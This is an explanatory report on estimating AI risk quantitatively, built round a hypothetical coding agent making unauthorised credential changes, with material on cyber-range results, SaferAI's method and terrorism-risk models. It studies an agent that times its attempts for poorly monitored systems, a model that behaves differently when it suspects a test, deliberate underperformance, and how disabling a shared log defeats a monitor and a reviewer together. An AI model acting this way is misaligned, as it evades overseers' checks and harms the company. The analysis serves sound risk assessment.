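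AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the institute's hardest cyber range, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The models had to take control of the research systems without human help, and the designers had not planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 independent runs give a 95% lower bound of about 78% on the success probability.

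An analyst who assumed the next model would perform like GPT-5.6 Sol would have put the success probability near zero. AISI had also expected the range to last. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the range took five months to build and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Success on a long task can jump more sharply than the skill behind it. If a task has ten independent steps, raising the success rate of each from 50% to 99% raises success on the whole task from 0.1% to 90%.

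GPT-5.6 Sol's failures may also have understated its ability. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) or different prompting. AISI also calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the newer models can do.

They are not a floor for the success rate of an attack on a real company. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Thesis9 list several ways in which the test differed from such an attack, and the differences pull in both directions:

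| Test condition | Likely effect on the measured success rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off | too high for public use |
| Automated defences, but no security team responding | too high |
| A setup error gave extra access to internal systems at the start | too high |
| Some Windows protections switched off | too high |
| No internet access | too low |
| Fixed agent software and budget, no human guidance | too low |
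| Small network with no cloud services or real users | unclear |

Whether a condition is realistic depends on the threat model. For an outside attacker, the extra access was an unearned head start. The coding agent works inside the company's network and holds a valid key, so a similar head start would be realistic in its trials. Leaving out the security team would be a serious flaw in those trials, because the company relies on its engineers to reverse the change. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test starting from outside the network separately from starting with a foothold inside it.

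Cost also limits how often an attacker can retry. According to Zorz, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, the chance of being caught would deter many attackers more than the cost would.

A test can also overstate success if its problems are too familiar to the model. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the IT firm noze, reports that the model scored 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may have been harder, but the drop is still a good reason to use fresh problems. For its trials, the company should check that the coding agent was not trained on the copied systems or earlier transcripts.

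### Ways to allow for the gap

The simplest correction is to add a margin, either by raising the measured rate by a fixed amount or by acting before the rate reaches the level of concern. Davidson and colleagues recommend this and give the example of Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of tries, and a capability threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks. In August 2026 OpenAI took precautions for an upcoming model, Astra, because it could not rule out from preliminary tests the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its framework.

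A margin is easy to add, but its size is hard to justify. METR's 2024 resources for evaluators include research on how to set one. The coding agent's company could use the fourfold gap it found in this version as the margin for the next. Multiplying the probability by four can give impossible values, such as turning 50% into 200%, so the company should multiply the odds instead. A measured 5% then becomes 17%, and 50% becomes 80%. The gpt-oss results suggest that a margin from one kind of task should not be applied to another.

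An analyst can also look at the trend across models. A checklist for AI developers, *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, recommends running the same tests on weaker models to forecast how performance will grow. A model that scores well below the trend may be underperforming, either deliberately or because of a fault in the test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 hacking challenges in one set, and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. The trend is easier to see in these scores than in the Zero Energy trial, where the success rate jumped from zero to 100%. A company with a similar all-or-nothing trial can record how many steps each model completes.

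Small samples can make chance differences look like a trend. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the same AISI range in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for the later version. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results over ten attempts each would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time.

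Stronger elicitation is the most direct remedy, because it replaces an assumption about the gap with a measurement. It also takes the most work, and testers have to decide when to stop. If another month of work raised the coding agent's success rate from 20% to 21%, its testers would have some reason to think they were close to the limit of their methods. If the rate doubled every month, they could not treat the latest figure as a limit. Either way, the result is a lower bound on what the agent can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer should publish the result as a lower bound, together with the test conditions, so that others can see what the test left out.

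The last option is to use a range of values. An analyst could set the top of the range at 100%, which is cautious but ignores the evidence that the safeguards usually work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the limits of testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a model has a dangerous hidden capability.

The company has already run the stronger elicitation, so it uses a range based on its two sets of trials. The 5% figure is for the agent with the original tools and prompts, and the 20% figure is for the agent with the improved ones. The company carries both figures into the calculation, each with its conditions attached, rather than averaging them, because a later update could easily bring the same improvements into everyday use. It treats a value above 20% as possible if the agent improves again or the engineers respond more slowly than they did in the trials.

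## Calculating the overall risk and its uncertainty

The coding agent's company can now multiply its three estimates. It counted 20,000 opportunities a year, put an upper bound of 0.1% on the propensity, and measured a success probability of 5% with the agent's original tools and prompts and 20% with the improved ones:

20,000 × 0.1% × 5% = 1 harmful event a year

20,000 × 0.1% × 20% = 4 harmful events a year

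If the events are independent, the chance of at least one during the year is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, in the first case and 1 − e^(−4), or 98%, in the second.

The 63% figure is the chance of harm if the agent's attempt rate equals its upper bound. A manager who saw only that number would probably mistake it for the company's best guess. If even a 63% risk were acceptable, the company could stop there. Otherwise it needs a figure that also reflects how plausible the lower attempt rates are.

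### Replacing the bound with a distribution

In a Bayesian calculation, the analyst works out the chance of harm at every possible attempt rate and averages the results, giving more weight to the rates that fit the tests better. With a uniform prior and n tests without an attempt, a rate p gets a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). Let m be the number of harmful events the company would expect if the agent made an attempt at every opportunity, which is 20,000 × 5% = 1,000. The chance of a year without harm is then about e^(−mp). Averaging this over the weights gives n/(n + m), so

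P(at least one event) ≈ m/(n + m) = 1,000/4,000 = 25%

The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on very low rates, which adds a square root:

P(at least one event) ≈ 1 − √(n/(n + m)) = 1 − √0.75 = 13%

| Attempt rate | Expected events, 5% success | Chance of at least one | Expected events, 20% success | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound of 0.1% | 1 | 63% | 4 | 98% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.33 | 25% | 1.3 | 57% |
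| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.17 | 13% | 0.67 | 35% |

Putting the average of 0.33 events into 1 − e^(−λ) would give 28% instead of 25%. This shortcut slightly overestimates the risk because the same unknown attempt rate applies all year, so harmful events tend to cluster.

All the rows in the table use the same 3,000 tests. The first row describes an agent near the highest attempt rate consistent with the test results, while the other two average over all rates. The two priors give different results because tests without attempts provide little information about how low the rate is. An agent with an attempt rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass all 3,000 tests 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in a million would pass them all 99.7% of the time. The tests barely distinguish these two agents, although one would cause a hundred times as much harm as the other, so the prior largely determines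 how much weight each one gets.

Other priors can give much lower figures. If the company had assumed before the tests that the attempt rate was equally likely to fall within each factor of ten between 1 in 100 million and 1, the chance of at least one event would be only 3%. Such a prior needs supporting evidence, and the company has some evidence against it, since an earlier version of the agent made 15 attempts in 3,000 tests. But the uniform prior is hard to defend as anyone's real opinion, because it implies that, before testing, there was only a 0.1% chance that the attempt rate was below 0.1%. The company should choose its prior before it sees the results and report how much the answer changes under another reasonable prior.

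More tests without an attempt would lower both estimates but would not bring them closer in relative terms. After 30,000 such tests, the uniform prior would give 3.2% and the Jeffreys prior 1.6%. Observing a few attempts would bring the estimates closer. With three attempts in 3,000 tests, the uniform prior would give 68% and the Jeffreys prior 63%.

### Carrying the uncertainty through by simulation

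The number of opportunities and the success probability are uncertain too. The company estimated the first at 15,700 to 24,300, and its trials put the second at about 2.4% to 9% with the original tools. A Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, can combine these ranges:

1. Draw a number of opportunities from a bell curve centred on 20,000, with 95% of its values between 15,700 and 24,300.
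2. Draw an attempt rate from the Bayesian distribution for zero attempts in 3,000 tests.
3. Draw a success probability from the Bayesian distribution for 10 successes in 200 trials.
4. Multiply the three to get an expected number of events, and calculate the chance of at least one.
5. Repeat 100,000 times, sort the expected numbers and average the chances.

With uniform priors for the attempt rate and the success probability, the results are approximately:

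| Result | Original tools (10 successes in 200) | Improved tools (40 in 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of expected events | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Mean | 0.36 | 1.4 |
| 95th percentile | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Chance of at least one event | 26% | 57% |

The chance of at least one event is almost the same as before, because most of the uncertainty comes from the attempt rate. The company can confirm this by fixing one input at a time. With the original tools, fixing the attempt rate at its average lowers the 95th percentile from 1.1 to about 0.6. Fixing the other two inputs instead leaves it at about 1.1. Further propensity tests would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than further success trials or a more careful count of opportunities.

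The difference between the two columns comes from better elicitation. The simulation does not cover this difference, so the company reports both columns and states which tools each one assumes.

### Why multiplied upper bounds overstate the risk

Multiplying the top of each range is a quicker way to get a cautious figure. With the original tools, this gives 24,300 × 0.1% × 9%, or about 2.2 events a year. That is twice the simulation's 95th percentile, and fewer than 1% of the draws would exceed it. The result is so high because it combines near-maximum plausible values for all three inputs, and all three are much less likely to be that high at once than any one of them is alone.

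The error grows when several factors are very uncertain. Suppose a risk is the product of three independent lognormal factors, meaning that the logarithm of each follows a bell curve. If each logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, each factor has about a two-thirds chance of being within 2.7 times its median in either direction. Its 95th percentile is e^1.645, or 5.2 times the median. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives

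e^(3 × 1.645) ≈ 139 times the median

But when independent factors are multiplied, the variances of their logarithms add. The logarithm of the product has a variance of 3 and a standard deviation of √3, so the true 95th percentile is

e^(1.645 × √3) ≈ 17 times the median

The figure of 139 is too high by a factor of eight. The product has only about a 0.2% chance of exceeding it, so an analyst who labelled it a 95% bound would be reporting a 99.8% bound. Multiplying low values makes the bottom of the range too low. These results assume that the factors are independent. If the factors tend to be high together, the true 95th percentile is closer to 139.

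Multiplying the upper bounds of each factor is cautious, which does no harm if the company only wants to know whether a risk is small enough to ignore, but it can distort comparisons between risks. The more uncertain factors an analyst separates out, the more the product overstates the total, so the risk someone has studied most closely can look the largest.

### Mean, median and upper percentile

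In the lognormal example, the mean of the product is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times its median. The mean is higher because a value several times above the median raises the average more than a value the same multiple below lowers it. For example, if an estimate is equally likely to be five times too low or five times too high, the true value is either 5 or 0.2 times the estimate, which averages 2.6 times the estimate. The three-factor product has about an 81% chance of being below its mean.

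The mean is the right figure for weighing costs. Suppose each harmful event would cost the company $1 million, and a safeguard that would prevent nearly all of them costs $300,000 a year. The mean of 0.36 events gives an expected annual loss of $360,000, so the safeguard is worth buying. If the company used the median of 0.24 instead, it would put the loss at $240,000 and wrongly reject the safeguard. Means can also be added across risks to get the expected total loss. A company that budgets for many small risks by adding their medians will usually set aside too little.

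The median describes a central case, since the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. An upper percentile suits a decision that needs assurance, such as 95% confidence that the expected number of events is below one a year. With the original tools, the company falls just short of that confidence. If a single event would be intolerable, the most useful figure is the chance of at least one.

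Suppose the company will deploy the agent only if that chance is below 20%. At a fixed 5% success probability, the agent passes with the Jeffreys prior (13%) but fails with the uniform prior (25%). The company could resolve this with more tests. If the agent continued to make no attempts, the uniform-prior estimate would fall below 20% after about 4,000 tests in total, and the estimate based on the 95% upper bound would do so after about 13,400. At a 20% success probability, these figures rise to about 16,000 and 54,000. Strengthening the safeguards may be cheaper than running that many tests.

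### Adding pathways

The calculation so far uses one attempt rate for both ways the agent can get a credential, from a file or from a credential store. If the rates differ, the company should calculate the expected events for each pathway and add them. Suppose 15,000 opportunities involve a file and the agent makes an attempt in 0.02% of them, while 5,000 involve the store and it makes an attempt in 0.1%. If 5% of attempts succeed, the expected number of events is 0.15 for the file and 0.25 for the store, so the store accounts for more than 60% of the risk with a quarter of the opportunities.

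The chances of at least one event are 14% for the file and 22% for the store. Adding these would give 36%, which double-counts years in which both happen. If the pathways are independent, the correct calculation is

1 − (1 − 0.14) × (1 − 0.22) ≈ 33%

In a simulation, the company draws values for every pathway, adds the expected events within each draw, and sorts the totals. Adding the separate upper bounds would overstate the total, for the same reason that multiplying them does.

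Splitting a pathway can also raise the estimate without any new evidence. Suppose the 3,000 tests without an attempt consisted of 2,250 with a file and 750 with the store, in proportion to real opportunities. The separate upper bounds on the attempt rate are 0.13% and 0.4%, and each gives one expected event a year. The total is then two expected events a year, compared with one from the pooled tests.

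Bayesian estimates have a similar problem. Using a separate uniform prior for each pathway, instead of one for the pooled tests, raises the chance of at least one event from 25% to 44%. With Jeffreys priors, the chance rises from 13% to 25%. Each extra uniform prior adds about a third of an event to the expected number, so splitting the opportunities into ten pathways would raise it to about 3.3. The company can avoid this by pooling the tests when it has no reason to think the rates differ. If it does, it can set a prior for the overall rate and divide that among the pathways.

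### SaferAI's six-step method

The coding agent's company could measure all of its inputs, but an analyst of deliberate misuse often can't. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, fills the gaps with expert judgment. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe its method in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
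2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these values for attackers who don't use AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of AI ability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how the values would change at different levels of those indicators.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

The number of attackers times the attempts per attacker replaces opportunities times propensity. Separating the number of attackers from the attempts per attacker shows whether AI brings in new attackers or lets existing ones attack more often.

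*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In one, criminal groups of about ten people attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware. The researchers assume that, without AI, about 10 such groups would each make 200 attempts a year with roughly a 10% chance of technical success, giving about 200 successful attacks a year. They chose 200 attempts per group as a compromise between three rough calculations, which gave 150 from the staff time available, 350 from known successes, and 400 from the number of ransoms a group would need to stay motivated.

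Their range of 1 to 40 groups shows how multiplied bounds can end up in a careful model. To get the 5th percentile, they multiplied low values for three uncertain shares: the share of ransomware affiliates at this skill level, the share that attack firms of this size, and the share that both steal and encrypt data. They multiplied high values to get the 95th. If each low and high value was itself a 5th or 95th percentile, and the shares were independent and roughly lognormal, the correct range would be about 2 to 19.

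Multiplying the most likely values causes a different error. The method fits a PERT distribution to each quantity, with a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the outer limits and m is the most likely value. If the published ranges of 1 to 40 groups and 75 to 500 attempts are taken as the outer limits, the means are 13.5 and 229. Their product is about 3,100 attempts a year, whereas multiplying the most likely values gives 2,000. The researchers therefore use the most likely values to fit distributions, then sample from them.

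### From benchmark scores to probabilities

To estimate the probability of success, the researchers divide an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and multiply the experts' estimates for the steps. The model uses the same formula as for independent pathways when an attacker can try several methods, and a separate rule when the methods exclude each other. If one way of removing stolen data works 30% of the time and another works 40% of the time, an attacker who can try both independently succeeds 58% of the time, but one who must choose succeeds at most 40%.

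Two benchmarks of 40 tasks each provide the link to AI. Cybench consists of hacking challenges, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Experts consider five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each one, they imagine an attacker helped by an AI system that can reliably solve that task (in more than nine tries out of ten) but no harder one, and estimate the probability that the attacker would complete a given step. Joining the five estimates gives a curve that converts a benchmark score into a probability.

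The elicitation took a lot of work. The ransomware scenario has ten factors, so five tasks would require 50 estimates from each expert, although the researchers left out factors whose starting probability was at least 85%. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers as a group and revised them alone. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. According to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five experts.

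The researchers join the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities depend on which. The benchmark scores are at the top, and setting them to a particular system's results changes the probabilities of the attack steps, the number of attackers and the damage, and therefore the overall risk. Each run of the simulation draws all its values from a single expert's estimates. This preserves the correlations between them, since experts who expect a large effect on one factor tend to expect large effects on others too.

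### What the cyber models found

The models compare attackers without AI to attackers using the best systems of October 2025, and to attackers using a hypothetical system that solves every task in both benchmarks. Estimated annual damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the 2025 systems, and rose further with the hypothetical system. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios. These results predate GPT-6.2 Astra and its success on AISI's hardest cyber range, so the 2025 systems are no longer the best available.

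The estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms. Some of the simulated experts' answers suggested that AI tools would slow attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the mean. Part of the decrease may therefore come from how they expressed uncertainty rather than from any effect of AI.

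The researchers could compare human and simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the simulated experts often gave lower estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, by up to 70%. The human experts' estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. More than three-quarters of the values in the human experts' distribution were below its mean, and reporting only the median would leave out most of the risk they estimated.

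Murray and colleagues also tested their review process by changing three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario and rewriting the reasons to match. The reviewing expert objected to all three, but he knew that some values might be false, so the result only modestly supports the process. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their models assume that defenders don't adapt and that attackers get past the AI developer's safeguards. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage rather than the chance of an extreme loss.

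### Is it better to ask for the total directly?

In the discussion below *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a commenter argued that researchers would get a better estimate by describing the AI system to experts and asking them for the annual damage. Experts could then account for effects that the multiplication leaves out, such as a surge in attacks once they become profitable, or stronger defences after heavy losses. SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier, and cited older research in which breaking a question down improved people's estimates. It added that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from. In the ransomware model, for example, gaining higher access rights was a bigger obstacle than moving between machines for attackers without AI, but the order reversed for attackers with the 2025 systems.

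SaferAI also said experts agreed more easily on narrow questions. The commenter considered this a poor reason to prefer such questions. If experts agree on every part but not on the total, they disagree about how the parts combine, and a model that fixes the structure in advance hides that disagreement. SaferAI answered that experts who are asked for a total may be imagining different scenarios, and that it hoped to use both methods in future.

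It seems best to use both the model and the experts' direct estimates, because a large gap between them would show that either the model or the experts had missed something. The coding agent's company could ask its engineers how many harmful events they expect next year before showing them the calculation. If the engineers expected five and the model predicted 0.36, the company would need to find out what the engineers knew that the model left out.

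### Estimating damage and testing a threshold

The developers of SaferAI's method and of another leading approach compared the two after a workshop with 22 experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls SaferAI's method scenario-based risk estimation. The other approach, from *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), uses Bayesian networks to judge whether an AI system has crossed from tolerable to intolerable risk.

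Both approaches use Bayesian networks. SaferAI models particular attacks step by step to estimate annual damage. The threshold approach models the wider set of conditions that determine the risk, including the defenders' safeguards, to estimate the probability that the risk exceeds a set limit. Crossing the limit could trigger a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment. The threshold paper illustrates the approach with AI-assisted phishing but does not propose a definitive threshold.

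The threshold approach can represent defences more fully, but it can require many more estimates. In a standard Bayesian network, a yes-or-no event that depends on ten other such events needs a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other. SaferAI's models need fewer estimates because they make stronger assumptions. According to the workshop paper, most current models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified.

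Some workshop participants doubted that more complex models were worthwhile with the data now available. Extra detail can make a result look precise when it depends heavily on poorly supported guesses. Jackson and colleagues instead favour using several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Even if the models give different estimates of the damage, they may still identify the same safeguard as the most helpful, which may be enough to choose it.

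According to the paper, the right kind of estimate also depends on the decision. Setting or enforcing a threshold may call for cautious assumptions and upper bounds, while a lower bound or a rough ranking may be enough to choose between safeguards. Scenario models cover only part of the possible harm, so many of their totals work better as lower bounds and are less suitable for showing that a system is safe.

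For the coding agent, halving the success probability halves the expected number of events whether the company uses the upper bound, the uniform prior or the Jeffreys prior. The company can therefore compare the benefits of two safeguards that lower the success probability without deciding which estimate is right. But it must choose an estimate to judge whether the agent meets the 20% limit, because the agent passes with one prior and fails with the other. It should make that choice before running the tests, so that nobody can pick the prior that gives the answer they want.

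## When the factors depend on one another

The company's estimate of one harmful event a year multiplies an average propensity by an average success probability. This works only if the coding agent is no more likely to make an attempt where the safeguards are weak than where they are strong. If its attempts cluster at the weak points, the true figure can be several times higher, even though both averages are correct. Dependence can also make events happen together without changing their expected number.

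### The error from multiplying averages

Let p be the chance of an attempt at a given opportunity, and s the chance that an attempt there would succeed. Both vary between opportunities. The expected number of events is the number of opportunities times the average of p × s, written E[ps]. Multiplying the two averages gives E[p]E[s] instead. The difference is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

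Cov(p, s) = E[(p − E[p])(s − E[s])] = E[ps] − E[p]E[s]

Rearranging gives

E[ps] = E[p]E[s] + Cov(p, s)

Suppose good monitoring covers 90% of the coding agent's 20,000 opportunities, and attempts there succeed 1% of the time. Monitoring is poor for the other 10%, where attempts succeed 41% of the time. The average success rate across all the opportunities is still 5%, as in the company's trials with the original tools.

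| | Well guarded | Poorly guarded | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities a year | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Success probability | 1% | 41% | 5% |
| Events if the attempt rate is 0.1% everywhere | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Events if the agent attempts only where guarding is poor, at a rate of 1% | 0 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The agent makes 20 attempts a year in both cases, so its average propensity is 0.1% in both. Multiplying the averages misses 7.2 events, which equals the covariance in the last row (0.036%) times the 20,000 opportunities. If the agent instead made all 20 attempts at well-guarded systems, the company should expect 0.2 events. The same two averages are compatible with anything from 0.2 to 8.2 events a year.

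The size of the error depends on the correlation ρ and on how much each factor varies relative to its average:

E[ps] / (E[p]E[s]) = 1 + ρ × (σ_p / E[p]) × (σ_s / E[s])

Here σ is the standard deviation. In the bad case above, ρ is 1 and the two ratios are 3 and 2.4, so the multiplier is 8.2. A correlation of 0.2 would still raise the estimate to 2.4 events. If either factor is the same at every opportunity, its standard deviation is zero and the simple product is right.

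The company's tests do not rule out the bad case. If 10% of its 3,000 staged tasks involved poorly guarded systems, the model made no attempts in 300 such tasks. That gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the attempt rate for those systems, which is the rate in the last row.

### Why attempts and successes rise together

The most worrying cause is a model that chooses when to act. An agent that wants its change to last has a reason to wait for a system that nobody is watching. Its judgement does not need to be very accurate. Suppose it recognises 90% of the poorly guarded systems but also mistakes 10% of the well-guarded ones for poorly guarded. It would then class 3,600 opportunities as poorly guarded, and half of them would be. If it made its 20 attempts among those, 21% would succeed, giving 4.2 events.

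Greater capability, such as better tools, can raise both factors without any plan on the agent's part. Suppose the agent has an even chance of getting an update at the start of the year. Without the update, the attempt rate is 0.05% and the success probability is 5%. With it, they are 0.15% and 20%. Multiplying the averages gives 20,000 × 0.1% × 12.5%, or 2.5 events. Calculating each case separately gives 0.5 events without the update and 6 with it, an average of 3.25. The same formula applies, with the covariance taken across possible versions of the agent instead of across opportunities.

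Some situations make an attempt more likely and also weaken the safeguards. During an outage, the permitted way of doing a task is more likely to fail, users are more insistent, and the engineers who would notice a strange change are busy. Suppose outages account for 5% of opportunities, with an attempt rate of 1% and a success probability of 24%, compared with 0.05% and 4% at other times. The averages are still about 0.1% and 5%, but the expected number of events is 2.8.

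Dependence can also lower the risk. If strict access rules often stop the agent from finishing its work, it may look for a way around them, and its attempts will cluster where the safeguards are strongest. If the company multiplied averages, it would then overestimate the number of events. It can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low without looking at where the attempts occur.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

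Terrorism analysts have long debated this problem. The US Department of Homeland Security has often calculated risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objects that the formula does not adjust for correlations among the three. He also argues that its results cannot show how best to divide a security budget, and that directly guessing the probability of an intelligent opponent's actions can give wrong estimates. He proposes instead a two-level model in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses a defence accordingly.

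*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches some level. A patient attacker sets the level high, attacks rarely and usually succeeds. The probability that an attack succeeds "given that it occurs" therefore depends on the attacker's patience, which the formula leaves out. In another example, the defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they are too unlikely to work. He carries out the third, so the two attacks that the defender ranked as most likely have a probability of zero.

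Their example with invented attack records is the most useful for an evaluator with test data:

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B works about twice as well as attack A for both groups. It looks harder in the bottom row only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the recorded attempts at it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against A, and if this pushes attackers to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. An evaluator could make the same mistake by pooling an agent's results across versions, if the weaker versions made most of the attempts by one route.

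The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) reached a similar conclusion. It judged the department's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes, which multiply the same three factors (threat, vulnerability and consequence), to be near the state of the art. But terrorists, unlike storms, prefer vulnerable targets, so threat depends on vulnerability. The review accepted the three factors as a way to organise information but called their product "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. It recommended writing risk as f(T, V, C), some function of the three, and supporting research on how to combine them, including with game theory, Bayesian methods and red teams (people who play the attacker).

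The National Research Council also noted that vulnerability and consequence are highly correlated in terrorism. For the coding agent, the correlation could instead be negative, because a company usually guards its most valuable systems best. Suppose a harmful event costs $1 million at a well-guarded system and $50,000 at a poorly guarded one. Multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $905,000 a year. If the agent makes attempts only on poorly guarded systems, the company should expect 8.2 events a year at $50,000 each, or $410,000, so multiplying the averages would understate the number of events and overstate the loss.

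### What the defenders replied

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of attack probabilities against a 2008 Council review. They agreed that terrorists adapt, so they proposed estimating each probability for a stated baseline of defences, motives and capabilities, then estimating it again when the defences change. Countermeasures against shoulder-fired missiles, for example, may deter terrorists from trying to use the missiles at all. They also pointed out that refusing to give numbers has drawbacks. In 1951, US intelligence officials called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When asked later what odds they had meant, they gave answers ranging from 20% to 80%.

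Ezell and colleagues conceded that a defender may be unable to tell whether an attacker has noticed a new defence, and suggested showing the revised risk alongside the baseline. They also thought game theory and other tools could be useful, since no single model covers every decision. In *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007) had already tried to include adaptation in the threat estimate by letting attackers shift between targets as security spending changes.

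In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot account for knowledge that the attacker has and they lack. Their opponents had complained that toy examples do not show whether the proposed alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample can disprove a general claim. That is true, but a counterexample does not show how large the error usually is.

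Much of the disagreement is about different uses of the formula. Multiplying the factors is valid if each is conditional on the one before it, which the Council agreed is possible in principle. It added that feedback, where a choice that affects one factor changes the others, "cannot be represented so simply". Ezell and colleagues' method can therefore give a fair estimate for today's defences, but it needs a new set of judgments for every defence being considered.

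AI evaluators have an advantage here because they can run the same model thousands of times with different safeguards, which nobody can do with a terrorist group. The advantage shrinks if the model recognises the tests, since a model that can choose when to misbehave would probably not do so when it suspects a test.

### Common-cause failure

Safeguards can also depend on one another, and a common-cause failure can disable several at once, as when a flood stops both of a reactor's pumps. Suppose an automatic monitor and a human reviewer each miss 1% of the coding agent's unauthorised changes. If they fail independently, both miss 1% × 1% = 0.01% of these changes. But both may rely on the same log, and then neither will see anything if the agent's change stops the logging.

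Engineers often use the beta-factor model for such cases. Each safeguard fails with probability Q, and a fraction β of those failures comes from a cause that disables all the safeguards together. The rest are independent. For two safeguards, the probability that both fail is approximately

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q at 1% and β at 10%, the probability that both safeguards fail is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. That is about 11 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their failure probabilities, even though only a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause.

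Adding safeguards can achieve little when they share a cause of failure. If a third safeguard in this model relied on the same log, the chance that all three fail would still be just over 0.1%, but an analyst who assumed independence would report one in a million. Giving one of the original two safeguards its own log would help far more, because the chance that both fail would fall back to about 0.01% if they had no other shared cause.

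Measuring β is the hard part. If the company tests each safeguard separately 10,000 times, it will see about 100 failures of each but learn nothing about how often both fail on the same change. If it instead runs 10,000 changes past both, it should expect about 11 joint failures, compared with one if the safeguards were independent.

Shared causes also affect the choice between safeguards. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, explains that picking from the top of a priority list may not give the best set of measures when their benefits are correlated. Suppose the company can afford two of three monitors. Monitor A catches 60% of unauthorised changes. Monitor B catches 50%, all of which A also catches. Monitor C catches 30%, independently of A. If the company chooses by individual performance, it gets A and B, which together catch 60%, while A and C would catch 72%.

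When nobody can measure the dependence, an analyst can set a minimum for the joint probability. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) discusses this approach for human errors in probabilistic risk assessment. If three engineers would each miss an alert 5% of the time, multiplication gives a 1 in 8,000 chance that all three miss it. A company that doubted this figure, perhaps because the same person had trained all three, could set a minimum of 1 in 1,000. Both the minimum and the assumption of independence are judgments.

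### The 1978 review of the Reactor Safety Study

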